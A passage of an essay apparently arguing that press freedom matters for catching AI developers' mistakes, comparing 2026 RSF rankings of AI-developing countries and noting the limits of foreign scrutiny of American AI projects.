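Press freedom varies widely among countries that develop AI. Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) ranks France 25th of 180 countries, Japan 62nd, the United States 64th, Israel 116th, India 157th and China 178th. The United States fell seven places in a year but remains far ahead of China, where the state can suppress nearly any story. American funding cuts have also closed or reduced broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, which reported news that Chinese censors suppress, so mistakes in China have become harder to discover too.

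If the United States lost its free press, citizens could still vote out the president, but they would know much less about what he or the AI companies had done wrong. The second premise, that free inquiry reveals mistakes sooner, would no longer apply to the country with the most capable AI. Its lead over China in AI would then be much less reassuring, even if people abroad still considered it a democracy.

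Other democracies could provide some of the scrutiny, as Australia's parliament did when it questioned OpenAI, and foreign newspapers could publish what American ones cannot. But they have little power over an American military project or a model that a company uses only internally. An engineer in California who discovered a dangerous fault might have to take her evidence to a reporter in London or Sydney, and her government could still prosecute her for it.
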